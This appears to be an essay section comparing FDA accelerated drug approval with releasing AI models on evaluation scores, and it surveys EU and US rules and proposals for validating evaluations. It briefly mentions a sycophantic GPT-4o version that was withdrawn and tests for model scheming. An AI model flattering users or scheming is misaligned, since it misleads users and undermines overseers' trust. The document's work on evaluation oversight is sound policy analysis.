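In medical trials, an independent data safety monitoring board reviews interim results and can recommend stopping a trial early. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) points out that this safeguard protects patients inside a confirmatory trial but not those who receive the same drug from their own doctors. An audit would have the same limit. A board could monitor harm counts in the experiment, but nobody would be comparing users of an unaudited update with a control group.

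Leaving vulnerable users, such as people in crisis, out of the live experiment does not solve the problem either. If the developer then releases the update to everyone, those users receive a version that nobody has tested on anyone like them.

### The record of accelerated drug approval

Drug regulators have approved products on unproven surrogates and checked for clinical benefit later for more than 30 years. The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992 in response to the HIV epidemic. It lets the agency approve a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit. The company must then run confirmatory trials. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trials succeed and can withdraw the drug if they fail.

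For a long time, the follow-up to accelerated approval worked badly. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a 2022 federal report which found that, of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials, 35 were behind schedule. Between 1999 and 2021, the FDA withdrew only six cancer approvals. Congress tightened the rules in late 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval, companies must report progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and withdrawal is faster. The agency has withdrawn 25 cancer approvals since 2021. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the FDA says it will not consider accelerated approval where an adequate confirmatory trial is not feasible.

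*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on how often the surrogate was right. It examined 90 approvals from 2012 to 2020, each for one use of a cancer drug, with results up to November 2024.

| Evidence on survival | Approvals |
|---|---|
| Trials showed a benefit | 27 (30%) |
| Trials showed no benefit | 30 (33%) |
| Unknown | 33 (37%) |

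In cases where the effect on survival is known, the drug prolonged life slightly less than half the time. Other counts are similar. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2024) reports a study of 46 cancer drugs approved between 2013 and 2017, in which 43 percent had shown a clinical benefit after more than five years. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, 34 of 102 confirmatory trials showed a survival benefit.

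These figures somewhat understate how well the surrogates did. Some trials were too small to detect a benefit, and in others control patients switched to the new drug when their cancer progressed, which hides a difference in survival. A drug can also improve patients' lives without prolonging them. Even so, a regulator had examined and accepted these surrogates, and a developer has no obvious reason to expect an evaluation that nobody has checked to do better.

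The FDA also often confirmed one surrogate with another. It converted 51 approvals in Naci and colleagues' sample to regular approvals, 26 of which had no evidence of longer survival. AI developers could easily repeat this mistake by treating the rate of bad outputs in deployment as final proof, since that rate is itself a surrogate for harm.

Despite the failures, early access was valuable. Naci and colleagues estimate that it gave older Americans about 76,000 extra years of life, 68 percent of them from three approvals. A few very successful drugs can make up for many useless ones. The reverse may be true of safety evaluations, because a few missed failures could cause most of the harm, and many correct releases would not make up for them.

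Pressure to approve can also lower the threshold. Exondys 51, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, is meant to restore a missing protein. Key FDA staff thought patients would need at least 10 percent of the normal level for a benefit to be reasonably likely, but the FDA approved the drug in 2016 on the basis of levels below 1 percent. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the drug's maker missed the deadline for confirmatory data and still sells the drug.

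### Confirmation and withdrawal for a model

A developer or regulator could borrow the structure of accelerated approval fairly directly.

| Accelerated approval | A model released on its scores |
|---|---|
| Surrogate reasonably likely to predict benefit | Score that has predicted live changes for similar updates |
| Confirmatory trial under way at approval | Registered forecast and holdback group in place on release day |
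| Progress report every 180 days | Forecasts and live rates published within weeks |
| Conversion to regular approval | Similar updates may ship on the score, subject to audits |
| Withdrawal | Return to the previous version, tighter safeguards, or an end to reliance on the score |

The second row matters because the opportunity for a controlled comparison disappears quickly. Patients are less willing to join a trial once they can get the drug from a pharmacy. Likewise, a developer has no control group left once every user has the new model.

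Frontier models differ from drugs mainly in how quickly they are replaced. Cancer drugs approved since 2014 have taken an average of 2.3 years to reach full approval and 3.2 years to be withdrawn, while new versions of a frontier model come out every few months. By the time a slow trial had confirmed one version, few people would still be using it. Confirming the evaluation score therefore makes more sense than confirming each model, because the score can carry over to later updates of the same class. Even that may be too slow for harms that take years to appear.

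Withdrawing a hosted model is technically much easier than withdrawing a drug. OpenAI began replacing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days, while the maker of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, kept it on the market for 30 months after the FDA proposed withdrawal. But OpenAI chose to act on its own. A rule would need to set the trigger for withdrawal before release, for example a rate in deployment more than twice the forecast, so that the company does not negotiate it afterwards with its most popular product at stake. Open-weight models cannot be withdrawn because people keep their copies, so confirmation would have to come from a period of hosted use before the weights are released.

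The trigger should cover more than the outcome the score predicts. Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that a surrogate predicts a drug's benefit but not its side effects. Avastin delayed the progression of breast cancer in its first trial, but later trials found no survival benefit, partly because more patients died from the treatment. Similarly, a model might produce no more harmful replies than forecast but make some users dependent on it.

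### What the law requires

As of late 2026, the main rules for frontier models in the European Union, California and New York require developers to assess risks, document the results and report serious incidents. None explicitly requires evidence that a developer's evaluations have predicted outcomes.

The EU's rules come closest. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter calls for a full risk assessment before release, lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, and monitoring after release. Signatories must take monitoring results and serious incidents into account and widen their assessment if necessary. They must review at least once a year whether their methods are still adequate.

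Some provisions address whether a test resembles real use. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), one requires evaluators to match the abilities of likely attackers and the context in which people will use the model. METR's (2025) model safety framework, which draws on the Code, lists external validity among the standards for evaluations, meaning that results should hold outside the test. A strict regulator could read that as requiring evidence from deployment, but a developer could try to satisfy it by arguing that its test looks realistic. The Code sets no error rate or track record that would decide between these readings.

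The Code also requires developers to forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and to state their assumptions and uncertainties. The forecasts cover what models will be able to do, not harm, and the provision does not require anyone to score them later.

A developer can skip independent external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, explains that this depends partly on comparable benchmark scores. The exemption therefore relies partly on inferring safety from benchmark scores, an inference that itself needs checking. The earlier comparisons between benchmarks showed that two models can score similarly on one safety test and very differently on another.

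The American laws rely mostly on transparency. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as closely modeled on California's SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists the act's main requirements as safety plans, transparency reports and disclosure of incidents within 72 hours. Lawmakers dropped an earlier requirement for third-party audits.

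Incident reports are valuable, but they cannot validate a score. Like counts of detected misuse, they do not give a rate.

New York may still be able to go further. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the law gives the state's financial regulator broad powers to write rules. Health agencies already have wording that such a regulator could adapt. Weir and Taylor quote the requirements of NICE, which advises England's health service on which treatments to fund. A company that relies on a surrogate must provide evidence that the surrogate is related to the final outcome, explain how it quantified the relationship, and analyze the uncertainty. Under NICE's guidance, an association among individual patients is not enough, particularly when it comes from a single trial.

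### Who can do the work

Only developers can carry out the whole programme, because they control releases and hold the conversation data. They also have the most to lose when a published forecast proves wrong. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 are a good precedent, but the company chose what to measure and when to publish.

The EU Code requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to test models alongside the developer, as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. With access to a model, these evaluators can reproduce its evaluation score but not its deployment outcomes. To check whether the score predicts those outcomes, they would also need the registered forecasts, the live counts for each version, and a log of all updates, including those the developer rejected.

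Outside evaluators might not need to read users' conversations, because a developer could run an evaluator's frozen grader on its own servers and release only the counts. The evaluator could check the grading by having the developer mix in invented conversations whose correct labels only the evaluator knows. Without such access, outsiders have to use public substitutes such as WildChat.

An earlier proposal, Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, would score developers on how well they predict their models' test results. A regulator would build a new, broader set of tests from the evaluations a developer has submitted. The developer would read a description of the new tests and predict, without running them, which ones the model will pass. If the predictions are hardly better than chance, the developer does not understand how its results generalise, and the regulator could demand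 more testing or block the release. Chan suggests comparing developers' predictions with those of a control group who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size.

Chan acknowledges that running more tests may be simpler, and that a regulator who punishes overconfidence may lead developers to exaggerate every risk. Another weakness is that the method compares tests with other tests. Predictions of live rates would be more informative, with the previous model's rates as the baseline. That baseline is hard to beat, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.4.

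In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that developers should publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and defend them before outside experts. One assumption is that the test task is a good proxy for the dangerous task, so a model that fails the first also cannot do the second. Others are that evaluators have considered every important threat and have brought out the model's full abilities. Barnett and Thiergart say regulators should halt development if a developer cannot justify these assumptions.

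This approach can cover catastrophic risks, for which nobody can collect paired outcomes. Experts can argue that no one could make a certain weapon without a certain skill, even if no attack has ever taken place. But they can be wrong about which skills are necessary, and a model may find a route they did not think of. Apollo's early-warning tests for scheming rested on a similar argument and predicted little.

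Barnett and Thiergart say that a good track record of forecasts could justify some confidence, but that none existed when they wrote. They also warn that few generations of models may remain before dangerous ones arrive. OpenAI's later forecasts for GPT-5.4 are a small start on such a record.
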